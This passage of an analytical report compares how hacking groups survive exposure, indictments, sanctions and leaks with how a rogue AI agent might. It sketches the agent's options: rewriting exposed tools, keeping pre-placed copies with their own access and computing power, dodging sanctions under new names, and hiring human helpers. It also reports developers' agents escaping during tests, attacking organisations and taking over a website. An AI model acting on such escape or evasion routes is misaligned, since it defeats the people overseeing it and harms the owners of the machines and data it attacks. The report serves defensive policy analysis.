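| APT28 (Russia) | 2018 indictment | About three months of silence |
| Careto | Public report | Shut everything down in about four hours |

Few groups carry on entirely unchanged. APT28 kept operating despite more than 20 public reports about it between October 2014 and October 2015, but during that year it introduced new kinds of deceptive email and used several zero-days, flaws that the software's makers had not yet patched. Dennesen and Siedlarz argue that it persisted because the Russian government wanted particular intelligence, whatever the publicity. They contrast it with FIN4, a criminal group that stole information useful for trading shares.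 FIN4 appears to have shut down after a single report in December 2014.

Swapping tools is the best-documented response, and most groups change as little as they can. In May 2015 FireEye and Microsoft stopped APT17 from hiding the addresses of its servers in posts on a Microsoft website. By August the group was using a modified version of the same malware that marked the hidden address with different words. Other groups now retool without waiting for a particular exposure. Symantec judges in *Relentless Force* (2025) that the Chinese group Daggerfly updates its tools continuously, probably because researchers keep exposing them. APT10 developed new malware while its campaigns were running, and most later reports hardly slowed it. The 2017 report did, partly because victims and other security firms had been warned beforehand so that they could all act together.

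Exposed groups seem to go quiet less often than they used to. In *Sony hackers still active, Darkhotel checks out hotel hacking*, Kaspersky researchers said in 2016 that groups used to shut down their infrastructure as soon as a report appeared, and sometimes did not return for years, but that several now stayed active. Dark Reading's *Disclosure Does Little to Dissuade Cyber Spies* describes the same trend. Groups may have become used to publicity. Columbia students suggest that Mandiant's report on APT1 had such a strong effect partly because nobody had published anything like it.

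Disbanding is the hardest response to confirm, because someone has to recognise the same people under a new name. One likely case besides APT1 is the group behind Operation Cleaver, which a public report exposed in 2014. Naumaan writes in *What happens when we unmask the hackers?* that its members are thought to have reappeared the next year as OilRig, also known as APT34. She also describes groups that retaliated. After the security firm ClearSky investigated Charming Kitten, for example, the group built a fake ClearSky website to steal the passwords of the firm's staff and customers.

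### Silence is hard to measure

The intervals above are based only on activity that a security firm could see, and exposure reduces what it can see. Mandiant had been watching APT1 through hijacked computers that the group used as relays. It measured activity by counting connections to command-and-control servers, then published details that made the group abandon many of those servers. Some of the missing activity may have moved to servers that nobody was watching, so the 33 days of silence and 153 days of disruption are better read as upper limits.

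In October 2019, the security firm ESET reported that the Dukes had been running campaigns, with several new tools, throughout the years when many researchers believed the group was inactive. Without ESET's discovery, researchers might have wrongly concluded that exposure had eventually stopped the group.

The choice of cases causes a bias in the other direction. The Columbia SIPA team picked notorious groups that had been exposed many times, which excluded any group that gave up after one report. Groups that quit for good also leave no later activity to study, so the published cases probably make state-backed groups look more resilient than they are. Groups are also getting harder to tell apart. Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) notes that many now rent malware or share tools, which obscures who is behind an intrusion.

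Analysts cannot calculate how far these errors cancel out. The evidence is strongest for changes of tools, since researchers can compare the old and new code, and weakest for claims that a group stopped.

### What each response requires

The easiest option for an exposed group is to carry on. It needs only enough targets that have not acted on the report exposing it, and a sponsor willing to accept a higher risk of discovery. A rogue AI agent would have no sponsor to embarrass, so it might have less reason than a spy agency to stop, unless discovery put the machines it was running on at risk.

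A group that replaces its exposed tools needs skilled developers or malware they have already finished. APT1 had hundreds of operators, but Mandiant traced its tools to a smaller set of capable programmers, so not every operator could do this work. A large staff can switch quickly when the replacements are ready. Essner describes attackers who upgraded all their tools and infrastructure within two days. Of the responses to exposure, replacing tools is the one an AI agent could most plausibly match, because it could write code itself and would not need to retrain colleagues. It would still have to pay for new domains and servers.

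A hacking group that pauses its operations after being exposed still has to pay its staff. A government can cover their salaries for months, but a criminal gang that depends on income from its crimes may find this harder. An idle AI agent would need no salary, but a copy of it would have to survive on a machine that nobody wiped or switched off.

An exposed group can regroup only if its members have somewhere to go. The Columbia SIPA team points out that China could move APT1's people into several other mature hacking units, while a country with only one such unit would struggle to hide the move. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be other copies of itself, set up before the exposure with their own access and computing power.

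All of these choices depend on knowing what defenders have found, and groups learn much of this by reading defenders' reports. APT1 left its unpublished infrastructure alone, and by 2015 APT28 was following the coverage closely enough to point one of its domains at Trend Micro's servers a day after a report on its attacks. An AI agent could read such a report as soon as it appeared and begin rewriting whatever the report described. If defenders block an intruder without announcing how they recognised it, the operator, human or AI, has to work that out from failed connections and lost access.

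## What do indictments, sanctions and diplomacy achieve, and could they work on an AI?

Security firms can publish a hacking group's tools, but only a government can charge its members, freeze their money or bargain with the state behind them. These measures have deprived hackers of income, partners and sometimes freedom, but they have seldom stopped a government from spying. Nearly all of them work by threatening a person or state with loss, and a rogue AI agent would have much less to lose.

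### Indictments

In the United States, an indictment is a criminal charge that a grand jury approves after seeing the prosecutors' evidence. It allows police to arrest the suspect in any country that will cooperate, and it helps prosecutors seize domains and accounts. It also puts detailed evidence of a foreign government's hacking on the public record.

The United States first charged known state hackers in May 2014, when a grand jury indicted five officers of the Chinese army unit behind APT1. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage* describes six American victims in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries. *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) counts 24 cases by 2019 in which prosecutors alleged, or the evidence suggested, that a foreign state was involved. The cases named 93 people, none of them high-ranking officials,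 and police had arrested 6% of them. The charges also came slowly. For example, prosecutors did not charge Russian officers with the 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee until mid-2018.

Goldsmith and Williams (2018), writing in *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* just after prosecutors charged two members of APT10 with a twelve-year campaign of theft in association with China's Ministry of State Security, call the strategy's results "a magnificent failure". The accused could no longer travel freely and might suffer some embarrassment, but China's gains from hacking ran to billions of dollars. Goldsmith and Williams also argue that charges without punishment do harm, because they show other countries that the United States can identify thieves but not stop them. Brookings' *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers* makes a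 similar case about four Chinese soldiers charged in 2020, who will almost certainly never stand trial.

Later events mostly support the critics. CrowdStrike found no sign that the indicted states' hacking was diminishing in 2018, according to Federal Times' *New report questions effectiveness of cyber indictments* (2019). Symantec later reported that APT10 had targeted Japanese companies for about a year from October 2019. In September 2020 the United States announced charges against five Chinese men over intrusions by APT41, a group that spies for the Chinese state and steals for profit. Mandiant found that APT41 broke into the networks of at least six American state governments between May 2021 and February 2022.

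Hinck and Maurer accept that charges have not persuaded governments to stop hacking, but argue that they hurt individual hackers, especially contractors, who have more choice than soldiers about whom they work for. A hacker whose name is public cannot safely visit or do business in countries that cooperate with American police, and intelligence services may not want to employ him again. In November 2017 prosecutors announced charges against three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese company that researchers had linked to the Ministry of State Security. The company disbanded a month later, though its staff may have found similar work elsewhere.

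Charges can also support later action. After the United States and its allies named several Russian military intelligence officers in 2018, investigators at Bellingcat used the names to find 305 suspected colleagues in a vehicle register. American officials have often imposed sanctions on the people they charged. Hinck and Maurer compare the whole effort to policing organised crime, where the police try to reduce criminals' gains and arrest them when they can. The record is respectable by that standard, but Goldsmith and Williams judge the policy by its stated aim of deterring China, where it has had little visible success.

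### Arrests abroad

Arrests are rare because most suspects stay in their own countries, but they do more damage than charges alone. In June 2014 Canadian police arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who had told military hackers which files about American aircraft to steal. The case drew far less publicity than the indictment of the five officers a month earlier, but later reporting suggests that Chinese officials took it more seriously. Canada also arrested Karim Baratov, a hacker for hire who had helped Russian intelligence officers break into Yahoo accounts. An American court sentenced him to five years in prison.

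Even when suspects are within reach, arresting them requires charges to be ready. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught Russian officers who had come to spy on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The officers held diplomatic passports and the United States had no sealed charges waiting, so the Dutch expelled them. Governments can also use prisoners as bargaining chips. President Obama pardoned Nima Golestaneh, an Iranian who had pleaded guilty to hacking an American engineering company, during negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme.

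The APT41 case shows that suspects outside China are the easiest to catch. The five Chinese suspects remained out of reach, while Malaysian police arrested two businessmen accused of profiting from the group's intrusions into video game companies. In July 2025, Italian police arrested Xu Zewei at Milan's airport. American prosecutors accuse him of stealing COVID-19 research for Chinese intelligence. In March 2025 they had charged twelve Chinese contractors and police officers, none of whom was in custody.

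### The Obama-Xi agreement of 2015

Diplomats can instead ask the government that controls the hackers to order them to stop. China first responded to the 2014 indictment by breaking off formal talks about cyberspace, according to RAND. In September 2015, after the United States threatened sanctions, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of commercial secrets to benefit its own companies. The agreement was not legally binding, and it left both countries free to spy for military and political purposes.

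Commercial hacking from China appeared to fall, but the timing makes it hard to credit the agreement. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviewed 262 intrusions by 72 groups that the firm believed were based in China or served its interests. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. It closely followed the indictment of the five officers, but it also coincided with Xi's army reorganisation and anti-corruption campaign. FireEye thought all three had contributed. Kevin Mandia, the head of the company, told Fortune (2016) that embarrassment from his firm's report on APT1, the indictment and the threat of sanctions had each played a part.

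Theft may also have fallen less than the figures suggest. FireEye could count only the intrusions it saw, and it still observed 13 groups breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan in the nine months after the agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *US China cyber espionage deal one year later* suggests that the hackers may have become stealthier or moved to other targets. Kaspersky, for example, reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in early 2016. Goldsmith and Williams attribute most of the apparent decline to better concealment and to Xi's crackdown on soldiers who hacked for private profit.

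Researchers began reporting a resurgence of theft in late 2017, and some thought the work had passed from the army to the Ministry of State Security. The agreement still had some diplomatic value. The G20 countries adopted the same rule in November 2015, and when the United States announced the APT10 charges in December 2018, twelve allies joined it in condemning China. But Xi's promise reduced theft for about two years at most, and some of that reduction would probably have happened without it.

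The agreement was also limited because a government can promise restraint only on behalf of hackers it controls. FireEye doubted that the government directed all 72 groups equally closely, and it saw no coordinated change in how they worked.

### Sanctions and Evil Corp

Sanctions freeze a person's assets and bar people and companies in the sanctioning country from doing business with them. They had an unusually visible effect on Evil Corp, the Russian gang responsible for the banking trojan Dridex. The gang stole mainly for profit, but The Star's *Russian ransomware gang worked with Kremlin spies, UK says* (2024) reports that it also attacked and spied on NATO countries for Russian intelligence before 2019. On 6 December 2019 the US Treasury sanctioned 17 people and seven organisations linked to the gang, according to Willkie's *OFAC designates Russia-based cybercriminal group* (2019).

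The sanctions hurt Evil Corp mainly through its victims. By then the gang was making money from ransomware, and American companies could no longer legally pay it. It therefore needed to hide who was asking for the money. Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues* lists the programs it used:

| Period | Ransomware |
|---|---|
| July 2017 to early 2020 | BitPaymer |
| From May 2020 | WastedLocker |
| December 2020 to about March 2021 | Hades and Phoenix CryptoLocker |

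Two more names followed, PayloadBIN and Macaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Evil Corp's LockBit Ties Exposed in Latest Phase of Operation Cronos* reports that some members then gave up the gang's own programs and used other groups' ransomware. One of them was Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, the leader's right-hand man. Computer Weekly reports that he worked with LockBit, a gang that rented its ransomware to many other criminals, from 2022. A victim who received a LockBit demand could not easily tell whether Evil Corp would get the money.

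Mandiant reported this switch in June 2022, and LockBit's administrator responded by listing the firm among his victims. The supposed leak contained no stolen files, only a denial that LockBit worked with Evil Corp. He had reason to deny it, since a proven link could have deterred American victims from paying any LockBit ransom.

Britain's National Crime Agency says that American indictments and sanctions in 2019 considerably disrupted Evil Corp. The gang had to rebuild and found ransoms harder to collect, and many members abandoned online accounts and restricted their movements. The sanctions reduced the gang's income for some time, but Eduard Benderskiy, the leader's father-in-law and a former Russian intelligence official, arranged security for senior members and made sure the Russian authorities did not pursue them.

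Hackers on a government salary have less reason to worry about whether victims can pay, so sanctions are better aimed at contractors and at companies that benefit from stolen secrets. Such sanctions can harm other interests of the country imposing them. American officials considered financial sanctions over the APT10 intrusions, but the Treasury Secretary blocked them for fear of upsetting trade talks with China. In January 2025, however, the Treasury sanctioned a Sichuan technology company over Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into American telephone networks.

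### Unmasking LockBit's leader

LockBit depended on trust between people who had never met. Its customers, known as affiliates, had to believe that the administrator would pay them and keep their identities secret, and victims had to believe that the gang would delete their stolen files after payment. Operation Cronos, an international effort led by the National Crime Agency, seized LockBit's servers in February 2024 and used their contents to undermine that trust.

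In May 2024 the American, British and Australian governments identified LockBit's administrator, known as LockBitSupp, as a Russian called Dmitry Khoroshev and sanctioned him. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* also reports that the gang broke its promises. It didn't routinely delete stolen data when victims paid. After an attack on a children's hospital in 2022, it apologised and said it had expelled the affiliate responsible, but the affiliate stayed, built another 127 attacks and collected several ransoms.

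LockBit opened a new website within days of the February seizure and continued to name victims after May. Israel arrested one of its alleged developers, Rostislav Panev, in August 2024 and later extradited him to the United States. In May 2025 somebody broke into the gang's control panel and published its negotiations with victims, but the gang still released a new version of its ransomware that September. The seizure, the unmasking, the sanctions and the arrest came too close together for anyone to measure their separate effects. Lumma is better evidence for unmasking, since it lost many customers after somebody published the identities of its alleged members.

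The United States also offered up to $10 million for information leading to Khoroshev's arrest. Rewards are meant to persuade associates to inform and to make hackers distrust their colleagues. Earlier offers of $3 million for Evgeniy Bogachev, the alleged author of GameOver Zeus, and $5 million for Maksim Yakubets, the leader of Evil Corp, had not led to either man's arrest five years later. An informant may reveal where a hacker lives, but the local police must still be willing to arrest him. In April 2025 the FBI advertised a reward of up to $10 million for information about Salt Typhoon.

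### Retaliation

Some critics of indictments want governments to attack the hackers' operations instead. Just Security's *Disrupt, Don’t Indict* argues that a state should answer for the hacking it orders, just as it answers for its soldiers, and that prosecutors should concentrate on ordinary criminals. It cites US Cyber Command, which temporarily cut off internet access for the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that had spread propaganda during American elections. Disrupting an operation can be quicker than preparing charges, and the government doesn't have to reveal how it identified the culprit.

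The article acknowledges that such attacks could spread dangerous malware by accident, harm bystanders or start a cycle of retaliation. It is hard to tell from public evidence whether they change a state's behaviour, because much of the activity is secret. Targets can also retaliate against softer measures. Russia blacklisted American justice officials after the extradition of a Russian hacker. It also hacked organisations investigating its doping programme and the poisoning of a former spy, apparently to discredit them.

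### What a rogue AI agent would have to lose

The table lists what each measure acts on, whether a rogue AI agent would have it, and who else the measure could reach.

| Measure | What it acts on | Would the agent have it? | Who else it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indictment and arrest | A person's freedom | No | People who knowingly help it |
| Sanctions | Money and business partners | Possibly, if it earns or spends | Those who pay it or supply it |
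| Unmasking | A hidden identity and others' trust | Only if it depends on trust | Helpers who want to stay anonymous |
| Rewards | Associates who could inform | Only if it has human contacts | Those contacts |
| Interstate agreement | A government's control over its hackers | No | States that could cooperate against it |
| Retaliation | Things the adversary values or uses | Computers, and perhaps its own survival | Owners of the computers it runs on |

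Authorities could not imprison a rogue AI agent or ban it from travelling, and it would have no sponsor to pressure, but they could still seize its servers, domains and accounts. If they captured a copy of the agent, investigators could also examine its software and records for clues to its other accounts and machines.

Threats might influence an agent that could understand them and wanted to keep running, but only if it also believed that restraint would spare it. A government can make that promise to a hacking group's sponsor, but it would be unlikely to let a rogue agent run on other people's computers in exchange for good behaviour. If defenders meant to delete the agent whatever it did, it would gain nothing by holding back.

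Sanctions are more promising because an agent may need money. In 2018 the US Treasury published the Bitcoin addresses of two Iranians who had handled ransomware payments, and warned Americans not to deal with them. It could do the same with an address controlled by an AI, even if nobody knew who or what was behind it. The agent might respond as Evil Corp did, by operating under new names. The gang needed months to introduce each new ransomware program, but an agent could open new addresses and invent names much faster. Sanctions would therefore depend on exchanges and other suppliers recognising the agent under each new name.

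Some measures would affect people who worked with the agent. If it hired somebody to open bank accounts, that person could go to prison, accept a reward or fear exposure. The two Malaysian businessmen in the APT41 case were in a similar position, since police could reach them but not the hackers. An agent that operated entirely through stolen accounts and hijacked computers would leave fewer people to target.

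Agreements between states could also help, although the agent would not be a party to them. In 2015 the United States asked China to give up something profitable, but a rogue agent that attacked both countries would give them a common interest in sharing evidence and shutting down machines. They would first have to agree that neither was directing it, which might be difficult after years of accusations like those over APT10.

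### Legal action against the developer

When authorities cannot punish an agent, they can act against the company that made it. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' July intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Attorneys general from 15 states had already demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

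California's case rests on two state laws. One forbids unfair and deceptive business practices, and the other lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

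The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be only $400,000, but it could be much larger if the court counted every misled customer. The state's demands that OpenAI give up profits and that a court order it to change its practices are probably more important.

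The European Commission is reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model attacked three organisations during testing. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that these could begin in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission says it has so far only requested information and is assessing the replies. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), the Commission said in September that it was investigating an incident in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly took over a German website.

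Since August the Commission has been able to fine AI developers up to 3% of their yearly sales, a far more serious threat to a large company than $2,500 per violation. But the EU's AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, though some legal experts doubt that the law covers this.

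These cases give developers a reason to contain their agents before anything goes wrong, much as charges against contractors can push a government to control the hackers it tolerates. A developer is in some ways an easier target than a foreign state, because it has assets and staff within the court's jurisdiction. But liability could also make companies less willing to report incidents, since California is using OpenAI's admissions against it. To avoid this, the law would need to punish concealed incidents more heavily than disclosed ones.

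A court order against a developer would not stop an agent already running on machines the developer didn't control. It would also be of little use if someone had stolen the model, or if the agent ran on an open-weight model that an unknown person had modified. Investigators might then be unable to find the person responsible, and the company that trained the original model could be in a country that refused to cooperate.

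## Who does the work in a hacking operation?

Arrests and sanctions hurt hacking groups because the groups depend on people, including some who aren't hackers. Someone has to choose targets, write malware, rent and maintain servers, break in, and translate and sort the stolen data. A criminal group also needs people to negotiate with victims and launder the ransoms. Once a group has more than a few members, it also needs recruiters and managers.

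Much of what outsiders know about this division of labour comes from two leaks. The first, in 2022, exposed Conti, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang that recruited several of TrickBot's top members. The second, in February 2024, exposed i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked for the state. AI agents can already do a good deal of the work described in these records, and some of the jobs exist only because the workers are human.

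### i-Soon

American prosecutors say that i-Soon, a company headquartered in Shanghai, broke into email accounts, phones and servers for the Chinese state from about 2016 to 2023. On 16 February 2024, somebody posted more than 570 of its internal files, images and chats on the software-sharing site GitHub, claiming to be exposing poor working conditions and shoddy products. According to The Day's *Leaked files from Chinese firm show vast international hacking effort* (2024), experts suspected an unhappy former employee or a rival company.

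i-Soon had more than 100 employees at times. BfV's *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), an analysis by Germany's domestic intelligence service, describes a sales presentation that offered teams of more than 70 people: a research group, three groups that broke into networks, and a support group. A job began when a client named a target. i-Soon then put together a team and chose or wrote the tools. The team got in and took the data, and support staff helped the client afterwards.

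The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* charges eight people who worked for i-Soon. They include the chief executive, the chief operating officer, the sales director and the heads of research and infrastructure, as well as people who mainly did the hacking. Prosecutors also charged two Chinese police officers, who allegedly chose targets and received the stolen data. Fortune (2025) reports that a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington suggested the allegations were a "smear".

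i-Soon worked with at least 43 bureaus of China's Ministry of State Security and its national police ministry. Most of its customers were provincial or local police, according to SpaceWar. It charged roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and more if the client wanted the contents analysed. Star Tribune reports that one local government paid less than $15,000 for access to a private website of Vietnam's traffic police, while a collection of personal information behind social media accounts cost $278,000. i-Soon also stole data without an order and looked for a buyer afterwards, but this did not always work. In one chat, clients showed no interest in material about NATO's secretary general.

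i-Soon took in tens of millions of dollars in 2021, but little of it reached the hackers. A former FBI analyst told The Day that many hackers in the leaked files worked for less than $1,000 a month, which is low even in China. Staff complained about their pay and threatened to leave. The company had trouble finding qualified people and recruited through universities and hacking competitions. Its staff also misread instructions. Krebs on Security's *New leak shows business side of China's APT menace* (2024) describes an employee who reported breaking into a university, believing it was on the client's list, and then learned that it wasn't.

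When people left, they took their skills with them. In May 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, a former i-Soon employee sent deceptive emails to about 63 addresses at the Department of Commerce and one of its agencies. The attempt failed, partly because the agency required more than a password to log in.

i-Soon was only a medium-sized company in a crowded market. Contracts often reached it through other companies, and one of those it dealt with, Chengdu 404, sued it over a contract, according to The Record. Researchers have linked Chengdu 404 to APT41. SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon* describes a company that competed for low-value contracts from many government agencies, and concludes that a contractor's past targets are a poor guide to its future ones. A state-backed group may therefore be less like a military unit than a supplier whose next job depends on who is buying.

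### Conti

On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, Conti declared its full support for the Russian government. Two days later an account called ContiLeaks began publishing the gang's internal chats. *Money Over Morals*, by Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023), analyses more than 168,000 of these messages from 463 accounts.

The gang had departments much like those of a software company. Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech* (2022) lists these roles:

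- Coders wrote the malware and the systems behind it.
- Testers checked whether security products could detect it.
- "Crypters" disguised the code.
- System administrators ran the servers.
- Reverse engineers took other people's software apart to see how it worked.
- An offensive team broke into victims' networks.
- Researchers studied victims' finances, and negotiators demanded the ransom.
- Human resources staff found and interviewed new workers.

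Conti also had several physical offices. Its departments may have overlapped more than this list suggests. *Conti Inc* (Ruellan, Paquet-Clouston and Garcia, 2023) sorted the chats by topic and found that only 4% of members kept to specialised discussions. This doesn't necessarily mean that their jobs overlapped, because people can talk about many subjects while doing one job.

One manager, known as Mango, counted 62 employees on 18 July 2021 and 87 salaried staff twelve days later, according to Krebs on Security (2022). He also sent the gang's leader this monthly budget, which covered only part of the operation:

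| Team | People | Monthly salaries |
|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 |
| Reverse engineering | 16 | $23,347 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 |
| Intelligence from public sources | 4 | $9,000 |
| New team | 3 | $4,000 |
| Total | 81 | $146,294 |

That is about $1,800 per person, which fits Krebs on Security's finding that most employees earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month. Patrick's *Conti leaks* puts typical pay at $10,000 to $20,000 a month, which is hard to reconcile with the budget. The gang could have afforded higher pay. Gray and colleagues traced about $78 million of income and $31 million of expenses, and the analysis company Chainalysis put the gang's income at $180 million in 2021 alone.

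The Conti gang had to recruit constantly, partly because low pay and dull work drove people away. Testers had to repeat their checks about every four hours because Microsoft kept updating its antivirus software. Managers fined coders for poor work and used the fines to pay a bonus to the employee of the month. Rival gangs approached some of Conti's best people, and Conti's leaders dismissed many employees as a precaution after security breaches.

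Some recruits did not know whom they were working for. Conti searched ordinary Russian job sites and told candidates that it made software for security testers. One programmer, who had apparently built part of TrickBot, asked what his software was for, and a colleague told him it analysed advertising. If coders discovered the truth, Conti offered them a raise. Recruiting under false pretences widened the pool of candidates, but managers then had to hide the purpose of the work from the people doing it.

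The gang also often paid its bills late. Several times a week, somebody in the chats asked for money to cover overdue payments for servers or domain names. In September 2020 an employee admitted forgetting to pay for a domain, which had probably made the gang lose control of some infected computers.

Much depended on the leader, known as Stern, who paid many of the salaries himself. German police later named him as Vitaly Kovalev, a Russian. The organisation was already in trouble before the leak. Stern went silent in mid-January 2022, staff began reporting problems with their pay, and a few days before the leak a manager told everyone to take two or three months off.

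### How Conti broke up

Victims largely stopped paying Conti ransoms after it backed Russia, according to TechTarget's *AdvIntel*. They may have feared that paying would breach sanctions. In April 2022 the gang attacked Costa Rica's government and demanded $10 million, then $20 million, but was not paid. Bogusalvskiy and Kremez (2022) report in *DisCONTInued* that the gang's administration panel and negotiation site went offline on 19 May.

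After Conti shut down, its members carried on in other groups. IBM's *Despite Conti shutdown, operators remain active and collaborative in new factions* names Quantum, Royal, Zeon, Black Basta and Silent Ransom as successors, and says that Quantum probably merged into Royal. Other members joined existing gangs and used those gangs' ransomware. According to IT World Canada, Conti's leaders also took over some small gangs, which kept their names and gained staff but whose own leaders lost control.

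BushidoToken's *The Continuity of Conti* (2022) argues that there was never one organised group, because developers, operators and affiliates worked with several kinds of ransomware at once. Whether or not Conti was one group, its members had skills that other gangs wanted and knew people who would hire them, so they could lose Conti's name, chat servers and leader and still find work.

### Access brokers, affiliates and money launderers

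A hacking group does not have to employ everyone it needs. Initial access brokers break into networks and sell access to other criminals. Gangs such as LockBit rent their ransomware to affiliates for a share of each ransom. According to *Inside ransomware groups* (Phipps and Nurse, 2026), LockBit asked for 20%, while another gang, BlackCat, took as little as 10%.

Researchers disagree about how Conti paid its affiliates. Phipps and Nurse write that it paid them a fixed wage, but Gray and colleagues examined 32 addresses that had received Conti ransoms and found that the money at 17 of them was immediately split by an exact percentage, most often with 20% going to the gang. The payment records are stronger evidence, but both accounts could be partly right if Conti paid wages to its own hackers and shares to outsiders.

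Gangs vetted newcomers. BlackCat interviewed new affiliates, LockBit asked for a deposit and proof of past attacks, and Conti may have required another criminal to vouch for a candidate. These checks did not protect affiliates from the gangs. In early 2024 a BlackCat affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, an American company, which paid a $22 million ransom. BlackCat's administrators reportedly kept the affiliate's share, put a fake police notice on their website and shut down.

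Money launderers move ransoms through a series of accounts and exchanges until criminals can spend them. Conti used contractors for this, but its own people were careless. Gray and colleagues found that digital wallets mentioned in Conti's chats had sent $4.3 million to Gemini, an American exchange that checks its customers' identities, so police could ask it who owned the accounts.

An AI agent could buy services in this market too. Brokers and gangs communicate mostly by text, so they might not notice that a customer wasn't human. But the agent would need a track record that other criminals believed and money for a deposit.

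### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea has placed thousands of IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Most of their wages go to the government, and some workers have also stolen data from their employers. North Korea also steals cryptocurrency, but this scheme earns money through ordinary payrolls.

The workers need help from people in the United States. An American employer usually mails a laptop to new remote workers and expects them to connect from inside the country. So an accomplice receives the laptop and keeps it running at home while the worker uses it from abroad. Investigators call a house full of these laptops a laptop farm.

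Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm from her home in Arizona. According to the US Justice Department, her operation helped North Korean workers get jobs at 309 American companies using the stolen identities of 68 people, and it brought in more than $17 million. She received pay cheques at her home and shipped some laptops abroad. Investigators seized more than 90 laptops from her home in October 2023, and in July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

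AI has made the workers easier to replace. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean operatives had used its Claude model to write CVs, pass technical tests and do the work once a company hired them. Some seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally in English without it. Claude could supply these skills, but someone like Chapman still had to receive the laptop and plug it in. Her recruiters had approached her on LinkedIn, so an AI agent might find a host the same way, without meeting them in person.

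### Which jobs can AI agents do?

Most jobs at i-Soon and Conti were done at a keyboard, and AI has now done some version of many of them. In 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, and a group it linked to the Chinese state that used Claude for most of the hands-on work in a spying campaign. The table compares the jobs in the leaks with these two cases, the Hugging Face intrusion by OpenAI's agents, and the North Korean workers' use of Claude.

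| Job | What AI has done | What still needs a person | If every worker were a copy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Searched for vulnerable organisations | Nothing physical, though people chose the spying campaign's targets | Remains |
| Developing malware | Written malicious code | Nothing physical | Remains |
| Running servers | Operated attack tools | A legal identity, where the supplier checks | Remains |
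| Breaking in | Found flaws, stolen passwords and moved through networks | A body, if the target is offline | Remains |
| Translating and sorting data | Sorted stolen files by their value | Nothing physical | Remains, but needs no separate translators |
| Negotiating | Set ransom amounts and written demands | Nothing physical | Remains only for extortion |
| Laundering | Not reported in these cases | Accounts in real people's names | Remains if the agent handles money |
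| Hosting laptops | Done the remote job, but not the hosting | A home address and a body | Remains only for schemes like North Korea's |
| Recruiting and payroll | Not reported in these cases | Nothing physical | Disappears, except for hired helpers |
| Managing | Divided an attack into tasks for other agents | Nothing physical | Becomes coordination between copies |

Neither of the two cases from 2025 shows an AI running a whole organisation. In the spying campaign, people built the system around Claude, chose the targets and approved the important steps. The Hugging Face agents had no human attacker behind them, but OpenAI was supplying their computers, so they did not have to support themselves.

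The work that still needs people takes up little of a hacking group's time. Everyone on Mango's budget could in principle have done their job at a computer. But an agent that needs a bank account or postal address cannot get one by running more copies of itself. It would have to steal an identity, hire someone, or find a method that doesn't need an account or address. For example, an agent that used hijacked computers would not have to open an account with a hosting company. An agent still could not do some kinds of spying, such as the work of the Russian officers who travelled to the Netherlands to get near their target.

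### What would copies still find difficult?

Copies of one model would avoid many of the problems in Conti's leaked chats. They would not need raises, burn out or leave for a better offer from a rival gang, and nobody would have to trick them into the work with a story about advertising software. Conti had to keep replacing people who left, but a new copy would have the same skills as the others from the start.

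The copies would still have to coordinate. A new copy would know how to break into a network but not which networks the others had already entered, what the client wanted or when a domain was due for renewal. The copies would need shared records, and an error in those records could mislead every copy, as a confusing list of targets misled i-Soon's staff. Defenders who found the records would learn about the whole operation.

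Copies are also likely to make the same mistakes. In the Chinese spying campaign, Claude sometimes overstated its findings and reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results. A second copy might catch an occasional slip, but it could share any error that came from training. Conti's testers could notice problems its coders had missed, partly because they were different people. An agent could get some of that variety by using several models, although it would then have to find and run them.

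Trust might also remain a problem among copies of an AI agent, because copies that start out identical can receive different instructions and information, and a hijacked copy could mislead the others. Defenders who captured one copy could study how it responds and try whatever worked on it against the rest. Conti's former members were harder to stop all at once because they had different skills and contacts and scattered into gangs with different methods.

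## What must hackers buy, and where can suppliers cut them off?

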